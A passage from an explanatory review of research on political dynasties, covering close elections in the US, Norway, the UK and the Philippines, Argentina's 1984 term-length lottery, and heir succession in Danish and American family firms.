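The main comparison depends on very few families. The percentages imply that about 22 of the narrow winners and 9 of the narrow losers had a later relative in Congress. If three of those 22 had no such relative, the difference would not be significant at the 5% level. Widening the margin to 5 points raises the counts to about 46 and 19, and the difference, 3.8 points, remains significant.

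Narrow winners and losers also differed in one respect before the election. In the 2.5-point group, 79% of winners and 87% of losers had held public office before entering Congress. Dal Bó and colleagues compared 12 traits, and if the traits were independent, the chance of at least one difference this large would be about 13%. The gap shrinks to 2 points in the wider group, and it is unlikely to explain the result because members who had held earlier public office were no more likely than others to have a relative enter Congress later. Controlling for the measured traits changed the 4.7-point difference to 5.1 points.

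Researchers later found that incumbents had won a suspiciously large share of the closest postwar House races, which is a concern here because everyone in the comparison was an incumbent. The 267 wins and 253 losses show no such pattern. Winners outnumber losers more clearly within 5 points, by 591 to 475, but this is expected because incumbents usually win, and they win a larger share of the races that are less close.

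Another weakness of the preferred estimate is that it uses a fourth-degree polynomial to describe how the chance of a later relative changes with the vote margin. Andrew Gelman and Guido Imbens later advised against this kind of elaborate curve. But the estimates for margins of up to 2.5 and 5 points use no curve, and both are significant. Without a curve, the estimates could be biased, because narrow winners may be more likely to have a later relative simply because they were slightly more popular than narrow losers. If this bias were driving the result, the gap between winners and losers should grow as the margin widens, but it falls from 4.7 to 3.8 points.

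The estimate could also be biased if long-serving members have fuller biographies that list more relatives. The directory should list each family tie under both relatives, so Dal Bó and colleagues checked for ties listed under only one. They found that about 2% of the links were missing and that missing links were no more common for members with short careers. When they counted only close relatives, who are harder to overlook, the effect was still 4.3 points.

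The average close race in the study dates from the mid-1880s, because it leaves out members born after 1910, whose relatives had less time to enter Congress before the records end in 1996. Dynasties have become less common. Between 1789 and 1858, 11% of members had an earlier relative in Congress, compared with 7% after 1966. The evidence that serving longer helped members' relatives enter Congress is fairly good for the period studied, but it can't show whether the effect is as large today.

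### Colleagues' election results as a second test

Dal Bó and colleagues used another source of luck. For a Democrat from California seeking re-election in 1892, for example, they calculated how many other California Democrats won re-election that year. If most of them did, the party was probably having a good year in the state, and the member was more likely to win for reasons unrelated to his family.

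The calculation leaves out the member's own result. If N members of a party in a state are seeking re-election, the instrument is:

(number re-elected − 1 if this member was re-elected) / (N − 1)

When this rate was 10 percentage points higher, the member's chance of serving more than one term was about 3.7 points higher. Using only this variation, the researchers estimated that serving more than one term raised the chance of having a later relative in Congress by 5.5 points. The standard error was 3.3 points, so the estimate is significant only at the 10% level.

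This estimate is close to the one from narrow wins, but it depends on a less convincing assumption. A party's good year may be part of a long run of them, and a member's son will usually belong to the same party, so he might win because the party is still strong and not because his father served longer. To reduce this problem, Dal Bó and colleagues dropped relatives who entered Congress within ten years of the election, and the estimate rose to 6.4 points. But Democrats dominated much of the South for several decades, so ten years may not be long enough. The narrow wins are better evidence, and the second test mainly shows that the result doesn't depend on a few dozen close races.

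### What heirs to a seat have in common

If time in office has an effect, g is above zero, but g could include the effects of a famous name, contacts, money or skills learned at home. Dal Bó and colleagues say they do not try to separate these causes. But they compare members who had an earlier relative in Congress with those who didn't, and the differences offer some hints.

- Heirs were about 6 percentage points less likely to have held public office before. The researchers take this as a sign that long careers do not simply inspire relatives to enter public service. It could also mean that heirs were just as keen but could skip the lower offices.
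- They were 3 to 4 points less likely to represent a state other than the one where they were born. A known surname and local contacts are worth most near home, while talent should be useful anywhere.
- They were more likely to enter Congress directly through the Senate.
- Among women in Congress, 31% had an earlier relative there, compared with 8% of men. Family ties may have helped women past barriers that kept others out.

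Heirs were also rarer in states with more party competition, which Dal Bó and colleagues measured by how evenly the two main parties divided the seats in the state legislature. Their estimate implies that if every state had been evenly divided, 4.7% of new members would have been heirs instead of 7.7%. The pattern was much clearer for senators than for House members, perhaps because a statewide measure is a poor guide to competition in a single district. It also weakened when the researchers gave more weight to states electing more members.

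This pattern is weak evidence that heirs succeeded through contacts rather than name recognition. If they succeeded because voters liked a familiar name, parties should want them most in close races, where a few extra votes matter. A party that always wins can give a seat to a friend's son with little risk of losing it. Still, states with one dominant party differed from other states in many ways, so the correlation could have other causes.

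### Politics compared with other family trades

Children in many occupations follow their parents. To compare politics with other work, Dal Bó and colleagues calculated what they call dynastic bias:

dynastic bias = % of people in an occupation whose father had the same occupation / % of all fathers in that occupation

A value of 1 means that a father's occupation made no difference. The figures for most occupations come from American surveys conducted between 1972 and 2004, and those for legislators cover members of Congress elected in the 1990s.

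| Occupation | Father in the same occupation (%) | Share of all fathers (%) | Dynastic bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 14.39 | 2.72 | 5 |
| Plumber | 12.50 | 0.85 | 15 |
| Lawyer | 10.16 | 0.57 | 18 |
| Doctor | 13.91 | 0.59 | 24 |
| Economist | 1.54 | 0.04 | 37 |
| Legislator | 3.55 | 0.01 | 354 |

By this measure, Congress is about 15 times as dynastic as medicine. The true figure for legislators is probably higher, because the researchers deliberately overestimated how many fathers had served in Congress. Only five of the 483 other occupations had a higher bias, and each of those appeared in the survey at most ten times.

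The ratio can mislead when one occupation is much rarer than another. Even if every doctor's father had been a doctor, the figure for medicine would be only 100/0.59, or about 169, so it could never reach 354. Yet doctors are about four times as likely as members of Congress to have followed their fathers, and more than 96% of the members elected in the 1990s did not have a father who had served there. The table shows that a legislator's child is far more likely than other people's children to enter Congress, but it doesn't show whether the few who get there owe it to family traits or to their fathers' power.

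### A lottery in the Argentine Congress

In January 1984 the Argentine Congress drew lots to decide how long its members would serve. The country had just returned to democracy, and voters had chosen all 254 deputies and 46 senators at once. The constitution required half the deputies to face election every two years, so half of the first group got two-year terms instead of the usual four. Senators normally served nine years, with a third of the seats up for election every three years, so some of the first senators got terms of only three or six years.

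Rossi (2009) used this draw in *The Causes of Political Dynasties in Democratic Countries* to study whether longer service helped members' relatives. Each party divided its deputies from each province into two groups, as evenly as possible, and a public draw decided which deputies got the longer term. The Senate draw was by province. Members' age, sex, party and province did not predict how long a term they drew.

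Two other sources confirm the lottery. *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians* (Dal Bó and Rossi, 2011) used the same random terms to study how hard legislators work. *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports that lots decided which seats had short terms and which had long ones.

About 10% of the 300 members had a relative enter Congress later. Using the lottery as an instrument, Rossi estimated that each extra year in Congress raised the chance of this by 1.6 percentage points, or about 8 points for five years. The standard error was 1.0 points, so this result too is significant only at the 10% level.

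The lottery was fair, but deputies who drew four-year terms served only about 1.4 years longer in total than those who drew two-year terms, partly because members could return after their first term. At 1.6 percentage points a year, that implies a difference of about 2.3 points between the two groups of 127 deputies, or roughly three people.

The estimate also uses variation that did not come from the lottery, because Rossi's instruments include whether a member sat in the Senate or the lower house. Senators served longer, but they may also have come from better-connected families. Rossi reports that his conclusions hold when he controls for chamber, though he doesn't show those estimates. The published version, *Self‐perpetuation of Political Power* (Rossi 2017), focuses on the lower house and again finds that longer service helped relatives enter Congress. It also reports that longer service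 helped members move to higher posts, which could have helped their families.

Longer terms might also help relatives because voters or parties reward the family for a member's good work. Dal Bó and Rossi found that legislators with longer terms worked harder. Rossi tested this explanation with an index of attendance, speeches and bills. Members who scored higher were no more likely to have a relative follow them, and accounting for the index did not change the estimated effect of an extra year in office.

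The Argentine result is weaker than the American one on its own, but it is still useful because it is in the same direction and comes from another country, another century and a real lottery.

### Does the surname explain the Argentine result?

Rossi goes further than Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Snyder and argues that name recognition is what members pass on. He offers three pieces of evidence.

He first separated relatives who shared the member's surname from those who didn't. An extra year in office went with a 1.4-point rise in the chance of a later relative with the same surname, but only a 0.4-point rise for one with a different surname. This gap is weak evidence that the name itself matters, because 81% of the members who had later relatives shared a surname with them. If the name made no difference, 81% of the total 1.8-point effect, or about 1.5 points, would still appear among relatives with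 the same surname, which is close to the 1.4 he found.

Rossi then looked at members with one of the ten most common surnames in Argentina, whose relatives would be harder for voters to recognise. Longer service did not make these members' relatives more likely to enter Congress. But only about 15 members had such a name, and the regression implies that none of them had a relative enter Congress later. With an average rate of 10%, that would happen by chance about a fifth of the time. Rossi got the same result with the five or the twenty most common surnames, so the pattern may be real, but it depends on very few people.

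The last test concerns married women in Congress, who can choose whether to use their husband's surname in politics. Those whose husbands had a well-known political name were 34 percentage points more likely to use it. This is good evidence that politicians think a famous name is valuable, but it doesn't show whether voters respond to one.

Argentina's electoral system is another reason to doubt the role of name recognition. Deputies run on closed party lists for a whole province, so a familiar name should matter less, as in Norway. A famous name at the top of a list may attract votes for the whole party, but party leaders decide who gets on the list and how high. A retiring deputy's friendships with those leaders could explain the result just as well. Name recognition may still have helped relatives in Argentina, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that longer service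 helped.

### Family background beyond political dynasties

Two studies from 2026 look at how much d, the part that families pass on anyway, might matter. *The Persistence of Power* (Chyn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used census records to find the childhood homes of 5,369 white men who held elected office in the United States between 1860 and 1940. It ranked their fathers by the wealth predicted from occupation, age and state. The top twentieth of families produced 8.3% of the officials, and the bottom twentieth produced 1.0%.

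Chyn and colleagues then used the abolition of slavery to test whether money explained this. They compared sons of Southern slaveholders with sons of other Southerners who had been equally wealthy before the Civil War. By 1870 the slaveholding fathers had roughly 7% to 15% less wealth than the others. Their sons were still about 0.7 percentage points more likely to hold elected office later, compared with an average of 1.1% for all the sons in the study.

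Money was clearly not the only thing that helped these families. But the test is less severe than the history suggests, because the average loss of wealth in this comparison was modest. Chyn and colleagues acknowledge that slaveholders' sons may also have had a stronger motive to enter politics after the war.

Having a father in elected office made no clear difference in the same data. The estimate was 0.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.4. Since the average rate was 1.1%, a father's office could have nearly doubled a son's chance without the study detecting it, so this result need not contradict those from Congress.

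*Fortunate Sons* (Feigenbaum, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compares members of Congress born between 1830 and 1950 with their brothers. Future members were richer and better educated than similar people, and their brothers fell in between. The study estimates that brothers shared about half of a member's advantage over other people, which suggests that family background and individual traits both matter a good deal. Congress has fewer political heirs than it did in the early nineteenth century, but the study found that members' advantage in family background over other Americans had held steady or grown over time.

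### What a local official's son gained

A father's office can also help his children outside politics. In *Fathers in Offices, Sons in Jobs*, Qiu (2026) followed the children of township, village and city officials in Ohio who took office between 1914 and 1928. She compared each child, before and after the official's term began, with a similar child from the same county whose father never held local office.

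After their fathers took office, sons moved into jobs that typically paid about 2% more, and the gain lasted for decades. A better childhood or schooling paid for by the office can't explain this, because the children were already of working age when their fathers took office. In 1940 the sons earned about 13% more than the men they were matched with, but there are no earlier wage records to show whether they already earned more. Daughters had no measurable gains in work, and they did not marry men with better jobs.

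Contacts explain this pattern better than fame or talent. Sons were more likely to get public jobs, mainly in local government and the local postal service, where local officials influenced hiring. The increase was smaller in cities that had adopted civil service rules, which limited officials' choice of whom to hire. Sons also got more office jobs in private firms, especially in trades that local governments regulated.

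Qiu measured jobs and pay, but not whether the sons later ran for office. Still, if a village trustee could help his son find work, a member of Congress could probably do more. A steady job with local contacts makes it easier to start a campaign.

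## Political families in the Philippines, Norway and the United Kingdom

Winning office in the Philippines makes a politician's relatives much more likely to hold office later. Researchers who studied close elections in Norway and the United Kingdom found no such effect, although about 7% of Norwegian members of parliament had a relative in national politics before them. Comparing these countries helps to show which advantages relatives gain from a politician's time in office and which they would have had anyway.

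### Winning a first election in the Philippines

Querubin's *Political Reform and Elite Persistence* (2013) reports that more than half of Philippine governors and members of Congress had a relative in elected office before them. It also reports that in 40% of provinces, the governor and a member of Congress were related. *Data science vs. Dynasty* (2025), by the University of the Philippines research centre UP CIDS, counts 113 of the country's 149 cities as controlled by political families.

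Political families in the Philippines are unusually easy to trace. In 1849 Governor Narciso Claveria drew up a catalogue of 61,000 surnames, and local officials gave a different one to each family in a town. Filipinos also carry two family names, usually the mother's and the father's, though married women use their father's and their husband's. Two people from the same province who share a surname are therefore probably related. Querubin checked candidates for provincial office against biographies and found that only about 5% of those with a shared surname were unrelated.

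Querubin (2016), in *Family and Politics*, compared candidates who barely won their first election with candidates who barely lost theirs and never held office. The winners were about five times as likely to have a relative in office later. Fiva and Smith report his estimate as a difference of 12 percentage points. If both figures describe the same comparison, about 15% of the winners and 3% of the losers later had a relative in office.

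The estimate is twice the 6 points found for the US Congress, but the American study measured the effect of a longer career, while Querubin measured the effect of holding office at all. His comparison may also overstate the gap because it leaves out losers who won a later race, and people who keep running may come from families more involved in politics. An earlier version of the analysis gave a ratio of four instead of five. The effect is clearly large, but its exact size is uncertain.

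Querubin attributes the advantage mainly to public resources. Philippine politics is largely clientelistic, meaning politicians win support by giving voters money, jobs and favours. Officeholders can use these resources to help a relative's campaign, but only if the relative first runs while the officeholder is still in office. If he is right, much of the advantage ends when the officeholder leaves, as it did for lobbyists when the senator they had worked for left Congress.

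### How families adapted to term limits

The 1987 constitution, adopted after the fall of the dictator Ferdinand Marcos, limited governors, members of the House and local officials to three consecutive three-year terms. Politicians who reach the limit can run for a different office immediately, or return to the old one after sitting out a term.

The Romualdo family of Camiguin province stayed in power despite term limits. When Pedro Romualdo reached his limit in Congress in 1998, his son Jurdin won the seat and Pedro became governor. Both men reached their limits in 2007 and swapped offices. Of the 83 members of Congress in the first group to reach the limit, 36 were succeeded by a relative at the next election.

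To measure the overall effect on families, Querubin used a difference-in-differences design. He measured how the chance of staying in power changed from 1946–1972, before term limits existed, to the years after 1987. He then compared the change for third-term incumbents, who faced the limit in the later period, with the change for second-term incumbents, who did not.

Querubin began with the obvious effect of term limits, which is to remove people from the office they hold. The table shows how much smaller the effect became when he widened the definition of staying in power.

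| What counts as staying in power | Members of Congress | Governors |
|---|---|---|
| The same person in Congress or a governorship | about 20% smaller | about 65% smaller* |
| The same person or a relative in the same office | almost 50% smaller | almost 50% smaller* |
| The same person or a relative in Congress or a governorship | over 80% smaller* | close to zero* |

\* The remaining effect is not statistically significant.

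Term limits therefore removed individuals from office but had no clear effect on whether their families stayed in power. This conclusion is less certain for members of Congress than for governors. In an alternative comparison of third-termers after 1987 with second-termers before 1972, term limits reduced congressional families' hold on power by about half as much as they reduced the members' own.

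Two facts make the result more convincing. Weaker incumbents seem to have reached a third term more easily after 1987, which should have made their families easier to remove. The data also leave out mayors and vice-governors, so some families counted as having lost power had only moved to one of those offices.

Weaker incumbents may have lasted longer because strong rivals preferred to wait for an open seat. The share of first-term members of Congress who won a second term rose from 45% before 1972 to 63% after 1987. The average winning margin in races with an incumbent roughly doubled, from about 15 points to over 30. After 1987, 63 congressional races were uncontested, nearly all with an incumbent running, compared with none before 1972. Candidates from political families, whom Querubin treats as stronger, became more common in races for open seats but not in races against incumbents.

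This looks more like challenger deterrence than anything Hall and Snyder found in close US House races. But television also spread between the two periods, and members of the Philippine Congress gained new funds to spend in their districts, so term limits may not be the only cause.

The Philippine constitution also requires the state to prohibit political dynasties "as may be defined by law", but Congress has never passed a general law defining them. According to the Wikipedia article *Political families of the Philippines*, the only anti-dynasty law in force as of March 2026 was a 2016 statute on youth councils.

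### Women who replaced their relatives as mayor

Term limits did change who represented these families. The share of mayors who were women rose from 9% in 1988 to 21% in 2010, with a sharp increase in 1998, when the first mayors reached their limit. *Political Dynasties, Term Limits and Female Political Representation* (Labonne, Parsa and Querubin, 2020) compared towns where the limit had forced the mayor out with other towns, before and after the limit took effect. Forcing a mayor out made it 17 percentage points more likely that a woman would run and 10.5 points more likely that a woman would win.

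Relatives of earlier mayors accounted for the entire increase in women winning. Women from outside these families were about 4 percentage points more likely to run but no more likely to win. Of the 342 women from mayoral families who won races where the mayor had just reached the term limit, all but 15 were related to that mayor.

Labonne and colleagues found a similar result in close elections. They compared towns where the mayor had sought a third term in a race decided by less than 10 percentage points. Mayors who won had to leave office at the next election, and their towns were 11.6 percentage points more likely to elect a woman in that election than towns where the mayor had lost.

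The chance that a female relative runs can be split into two parts:

chance that a female relative runs = chance that any relative runs × share of those relatives who are women

Term limits raised the chance that an incumbent's relative would run by about 46 percentage points. Before the limits took effect, women made up 15% of the relatives who ran. If that share had stayed the same, the chance of a female relative running would have risen by 46 × 0.15 = 6.9 points. It rose by about 24 points because women's share of these candidates tripled to 45%.

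Labonne and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. Mayors who reach their term limit are often younger than those who retire by choice, so their sons may be too young to run. Mayors who hope to return may also prefer a relative who will step aside after one term. Filipinos call these stand-ins "benchwarmers". Female relatives were three times as likely as male relatives to serve a single term and then make way for the former mayor.

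A family's talent and wealth do not suddenly change when a mayor's third term ends, so they can't explain why so many relatives ran at that moment, though they might help explain why those relatives won. A wife with no political record could also have benefited from her surname, her husband's control of the town budget or the family's ties to other families.

### Marriage ties and votes

In *Politician Family Networks and Electoral Outcomes*, Cruz, Labonne and Querubin (2017) studied those ties using data on 20 million people in 15,000 villages. Because Filipinos have two family names, a person's full name usually shows a marriage between two families. Former president Benigno Cojuangco Aquino's name, for example, shows a marriage between the Cojuangcos and the Aquinos.

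An earlier version of the study, Cruz, Labonne and Querubin's *Politician Family Networks and Electoral Outcomes* (2015), explains how they used these marriages to map the connections between families and measure how central each family was. One measure, betweenness, is high for families that link others:

betweenness = average, over all pairs of other families, of (shortest chains of marriages that pass through this family / all shortest chains between the pair)

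Suppose four equally short chains of marriages connect the Reyes and Cruz families, and one of those chains passes through the Santos family. The Santos family scores 1/4 for that pair. A second measure scores a family higher when the families it has married into are well connected themselves.

Candidates for mayor in 2010 came from families that were, on average, at about the 90th percentile of centrality in their town. Such families might also be richer or larger, so Cruz and colleagues compared the same candidate's votes in different villages. A candidate's education, charm and total wealth are the same in every village, but the family may be more central in some villages than in others.

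Candidates won a larger share of the vote where their families were more central. A one-standard-deviation increase in centrality was associated with a 0.06-standard-deviation increase in vote share. The effect is modest. If the standard deviation of vote share were 15 points, for example, it would amount to about 0.9 points. That could still decide a close race, and it does not include whatever helped central families produce candidates in the first place.

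Wealth could still bias this comparison if a family owned most of its land in the villages where it was also best connected. Cruz and colleagues checked this using measures of landownership and colonial-era standing, and they report in the published study that the effect of networks is independent of wealth, historical elite status and earlier office. They also accounted for the number of relatives in each village and those relatives' education and occupations. The pattern remained among candidates whose families had never run for mayor, so those families can't have used the mayor's office to arrange the marriages that made them central.

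Cruz and colleagues also argue against name recognition as the explanation, with three pieces of evidence.

- Candidates won more votes in villages where their party colleagues' families were central, even though voters choose a candidate for each office separately. A colleague's surname can't make the candidate's own name familiar, though an endorsement from a well-known family might still win votes.
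- Centrality made no difference for candidates who ran unopposed. This is weaker evidence, because a familiar name also matters less when voters have nobody else to choose.
- In a survey of 284 villages, voters did not rate central candidates as more honest, approachable or experienced, but they did see them as better connected politically.

The survey suggests that family connections help candidates buy votes. Reports of vote buying were 0.24 standard deviations higher where a challenger's family was one standard deviation more central. Relatives can hand out the money and make sure that people vote as agreed, and voters may feel bound by loyalty to the family. But the survey covered only two provinces. It also asked whether any candidate had bought votes, so incumbents may have done some of the buying in response to a strong challenger.

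Politicians' relatives have their own reasons to help. *Do Politicians' Relatives get Better Jobs?* (Fafchamps and Labonne, 2016) used close elections to study how political ties affect people's work. Cruz and colleagues cite its finding that relatives of elected local officials are more likely to have better-paid jobs.

In the Philippines, a family can have useful ties before any member wins office, and winning gives it access to public resources. Querubin argues that families take the place of weak political parties by recruiting candidates and protecting a shared reputation. Families can also discipline their members. The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ, 2025) reported that the Marcos family put up a candidate to defeat one of its more independent members, a cousin of the president who was running for mayor of Laoag City.

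This makes reform harder. Cruz said in the American Economic Association's *All in the family* (2017) that banning dynastic candidates or limiting terms would not solve the problem, because whatever replaces the families may not work like a proper party.

### How a Norwegian candidate barely misses a seat

Norway has strong parties. In parliamentary elections, delegates from each local party rank the candidates on its list, and voters can't change the order. If a party wins three seats, the first three people on its list enter parliament.

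In this example, the third candidate is a marginal winner and the fourth is a marginal loser. Whether the party gets a third or fourth seat depends on the votes for every party in the district, so the cutoff is not a fixed percentage. Fiva and Smith therefore measured the smallest change in votes, across all parties, that would have given the party one more seat or one fewer.

The lists of Norway's main parties from 1953 to 1981 include about 13,300 candidacies, counting each run by the same candidate separately. Fiva and Smith's 2016 working paper classes 84% of them as hopeless and 5% as safe. The remaining 1,472 are marginal, and the main estimates use the closest of these. Parties can't predict where the cutoff for a seat will fall, and marginal winners and losers show no sign of the sorting that caused concern in US House races.

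In Norway, barely winning a seat raised a candidate's chance of winning one at the next election by 24 percentage points and added about 1.7 terms to the candidate's career, but Fiva and Smith found no evidence that it helped the candidate's relatives. Close to the cutoff, about 4% of both winners and losers had a relative who later became a member of parliament or a cabinet minister. After accounting for year, party, district, list position, occupation and sex, the estimated effect of winning on this chance was −1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6 to 2.

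Losing candidates' relatives are harder to trace, and missing some of them would make winning appear to help relatives more than it did. This bias is therefore unlikely to explain why Fiva and Smith found no effect.

### Could the study have found an effect as large as the American one?

The confidence interval excludes the 6-point American estimate. With a standard error of 2.0 points, a study like this would detect a true effect of 6 points about 85% of the time, but an effect of 3.6 points, the lower of the main American estimates, only about 44% of the time.

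The interval also excludes an effect of 3.6 points, but only with the controls included. Without them, the estimate is −0.6 points with a standard error of 2.4, which gives an interval from about −5.3 to 4.1. The Norwegian data are therefore good evidence against an effect of 6 points and weaker evidence against one of 3.6. They also can't exclude a small effect, such as 2 points, which would still mean that winning made it about 50% more likely that a relative would later hold office.

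Many marginal losers also served in parliament at some other time, which makes the result harder to interpret. The losers closest to the cutoff served an average of 1.1 terms over their careers, compared with 2.8 for the winners. If most of the benefit to relatives came from a politician's first term, relatives of both groups would have gained and the difference between them would be small. The result shows that extra time in parliament did little for relatives, but it doesn't show clearly what would have happened if the politician had never served.

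This weakens the contrast with the Philippines, because the losing candidates in Querubin's study never held office. The contrast with the United States is fairer, because everyone in that comparison had already served a term.

### Two results from the United Kingdom

British voters choose between named candidates in single-seat districts, as Americans do, but they pay more attention to parties. Fiva and Smith report that Brenda Van Coppenolle found no effect on relatives when members of the House of Commons won their first re-election (*Political Dynasties in the UK House of Commons: The Null Effect of Narrow Electoral Selection*, 2017).

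| Country | Winners and losers in the comparison | Effect of winning on relatives' later chance of office (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | First-time candidates; losers never served | about 12 |
| United States | Members seeking a second term | about 6 |
| Norway | Candidates for a party's last seat; many losers served at another time | −1.9 (−6 to 2) |
| United Kingdom | Members seeking a second term | no effect found |

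Van Coppenolle (2024), in *Unbreakable Legacies?*, found that British members of Parliament whose constituencies were abolished in 1885 were less likely to have relatives enter the Commons over the next few decades. Parliament had abolished constituencies with fewer than 15,000 inhabitants and merged them into larger ones. She compared members whose constituencies fell just below that limit with members whose constituencies were just above it.

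These members kept their surnames, their fortunes and any friends among the party leaders, but lost a familiar local electorate and perhaps an organisation built around it. So the result is evidence that local ties helped heirs in late Victorian Britain. It can't show whether the important ties were with voters, who might remember a member's name and work, or with the people who organised local politics.

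The two British results are compatible. A member who barely lost re-election might still have had a local following to pass on, while a member whose constituency disappeared had much less of one. Members whose constituencies disappeared also served about two years less on average, but if one re-election made no difference to relatives, the shorter careers are unlikely to be the main reason.

### Do party networks explain the families that remain?

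Fiva and Smith think contacts inside the party, rather than extra time in office, sustain Norway's political families. A candidate who narrowly misses a seat may still know the people who draw up the next list, so a daughter can benefit even though her father lost. The most influential politicians usually have safe list positions, so a study of marginal candidates leaves them out.

They found some support for this among the 519 people who served in parliament between 1953 and 1981. About 8% of those who had ever headed their party's list had a relative follow them into national politics, compared with 2% of the others. Among members who became cabinet ministers, 12% had a relative follow them, compared with 4% of the rest. The number of terms served made no clear difference.

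These comparisons suggest that a member's standing in the party matters more than length of service, but they can't rule out selection, because people who lead lists and ministries may have talents or education that their children share. The difference for ministers is also uncertain, because only 76 members had served in the cabinet, and 12% of them is about nine people.

*Climbing the ranks* (Fiva and Røhr, 2018) offers better evidence that parties control careers. It covers Norwegian local elections from 2003 to 2015, in which voters can influence which candidates on a list win. Barely winning a council seat raised a candidate's chance of winning next time by about 9 percentage points, a 43% increase. Voters did not seem to contribute to this increase. Winners and losers ran again at about the same rate, but parties moved the winners to safer positions on the list.

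This supports the idea that parties act as gatekeepers but also raises a problem for Fiva and Smith's explanation. If winning a seat improves a politician's position in the party, and contacts in the party help relatives, then winning should help relatives at least a little. Parties may be rewarding winners for experience that their children don't share, or a relative may need the backing of someone much more powerful than an ordinary member. The association with list leaders and ministers fits the second possibility but doesn't exclude the first.

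Argentine deputies also run on closed party lists, but Rossi's evidence, though imprecise, suggests that longer service helped their relatives. Party leaders in Argentina may have responded to different favours, or the effect may come from resources that Norwegian members don't control.

Family life could also explain the Norwegian pattern, even if party networks played no role. Children who grow up around campaigns may join a party young and learn how it works, whether or not their parent wins. Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers can't distinguish the effect of upbringing from that of party contacts, because children in both groups would have had the same upbringing.

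If party networks are the main cause, several other patterns should appear:

- Parties should give heirs better list positions than equally experienced newcomers, starting with their first candidacy. Fiva and Smith say that heirs tend to get privileged positions, but they don't make this comparison.
- Heirs with a different surname should do as well as those who share the politician's name. If voters' memory of the name is what matters, they should do worse.
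- The advantage should be strongest in the relative's own party and district, and it should weaken as the politician's allies stop choosing candidates. A name that voters remember would not lose its value when convention delegates change.

Testing the last prediction would require records of who attended the nominating conventions and how they were connected to the candidates. Fiva and Smith's data contain the lists the delegates produced, but not the delegates' names or votes.

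## How heirs perform in family firms and in office

Politicians' relatives may win office through contacts, money or a familiar name, but none of these makes them good at the job. Economists have studied heirs' performance mainly in family firms, where they can see from the accounts how profits changed after an heir took over. In Denmark and the United States, firms that chose heirs became less profitable than firms that chose outsiders. Heirs did better in Japan, where a family can adopt a talented adult and put him in charge. In India, villages represented by politicians' heirs ended up poorer than similar villages.

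The usual measure of a firm's performance is operating return on assets, which is operating income divided by the value of the firm's assets. A firm with assets of $100 million and operating income of $12 million has a return of 12%.

### Danish firms and the first-born child

Families decide who takes over and when, so a direct comparison between heirs and outsiders is misleading. An owner may hand a thriving business to his son but hire an outsider to rescue one in trouble. In *Inside the Family Firm*, Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2007) found that Danish families were more likely to keep the top job in the family when they expected the firm to do better. Heirs would then look good even if they added nothing. Comparing profits before and after the handover doesn't remove the problem, because the family may know about a big new contract that hasn't reached the accounts yet.

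Bennedsen and colleagues therefore used the sex of the departing chief executive's first-born child as an instrumental variable. Sons are more likely than daughters to take over a family firm, so a first-born son makes a family succession more likely. The child's sex is nearly random and is set decades before anyone knows how the firm will be doing at the handover. The number of sons would be a worse instrument, because parents who badly want a male heir may keep having children until they get one, and such parents may also run their firms differently.

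Using this instrument, they estimated that a family succession lowered the return on assets by at least 4 percentage points. An ordinary regression showed a much smaller fall, as expected if families tend to hand over to an heir when prospects are good. The fall was greatest in larger firms, fast-growing industries and industries with highly skilled workers, where a manager's ability probably matters most.

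The estimate would be wrong if the first-born child's sex also affected profits in some other way. For example, an owner with a son may expect to keep the firm in the family, and so work harder or invest more in the years before he retires. Profits would then be unusually high before the handover, and the fall afterwards would partly reflect the loss of the father's extra effort. Comparing profits before the handover between owners with first-born sons and owners with first-born daughters can reveal a large difference, but could miss a small one.

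The estimate also applies only to families whose choice depended on the child's sex. It excludes owners who would pick their most capable child in any case and those who would always hire an outsider. The 4-point fall is therefore the effect of appointing an heir partly because he was a boy, and a daughter chosen over her brothers might do much better.

### American heirs and where they went to college

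In *Inherited Control and Firm Performance* (2006), Pérez-González studied 335 changes of chief executive at American listed companies between 1980 and 2001. Each company was at least a generation old and had a large shareholder, a founder who was still involved, or several relatives among its directors, managers or shareholders. In 122 cases the new chief executive was related by blood or marriage to the previous one, to the founder or to a large shareholder.

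He compared each company's average return in the three years before the change with its average in the three years after. He also divided the heirs by whether they had attended one of the 189 American colleges that a 1980 guide rated "very competitive" or better.

| New chief executive | Successions | Change in operating return on assets (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 213 | +0.21 |
| Relative | 122 | −1.88 |
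| Relative who attended a selective college | 68 | +0.05 |
| Relative who attended a less selective college | 54 | −4.31 |

Returns fell by 1.88 points under relatives and rose by 0.21 points under unrelated managers. The gap of 2.09 points is about 15% of the return these companies earned before the change of manager. The 54 heirs from less selective colleges account for the whole decline. Returns fell at 40 of their companies, while heirs outside this group did about as well as unrelated managers.

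A weaker education probably doesn't explain why heirs from less selective colleges did worse, because unrelated managers from such colleges did no worse than other unrelated managers. Pérez-González argues that the unrelated managers had already proved themselves in earlier jobs, so their college added little information about them. An heir may never have had to compete at work, so a place at a selective college is one of the few signs of ability or drive. The result doesn't show whether the heirs who did worse lacked talent or saw no need to use it because their families were rich.

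Chance did not determine which companies in this study appointed heirs. Still, profits had not been falling significantly faster before the change in leadership at companies that chose relatives. If American families also prefer to hand over when prospects are good, the comparison understates the damage. The study therefore supports the Danish result, but it also found that more than half of the heirs did no detectable harm. Inheriting the job seems to be a problem mainly when the heir has not been tested in some other way.

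### Founders and their descendants

Some studies have found that family firms do better than others. Much of their disagreement with the evidence above comes from counting founders and heirs together. Belén Villalonga and Raphael Amit separated them in a 2006 study of large American companies. As Pérez-González reports, they found that founding families added value only when the founder was still active as an executive or director. Companies with a descendant as chief executive were worth less.

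Few founders build a company large enough to join a stock exchange, so the successor to one who does will often do worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a founder's ability is 2 standard deviations above average and that the correlation in ability between parents and children is 0.4. The expected ability of the founder's child is then 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 standard deviations above average. An heir at that level is abler than about 79% of people but can still be a poor replacement for the founder.

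Choosing from a small family makes this worse. If the candidates' abilities are spread evenly from worst to best, and the family can tell who is best, the expected rank of the best of n candidates is:

expected percentile = 100 × n / (n + 1)

An only child would on average be at the 50th percentile of talent, the better of two children at the 67th, and the best of 20 managers at the 95th. This calculation ignores any talent that children inherit, but even talented parents would get a better successor by considering more people.

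### Adopted heirs in Japan

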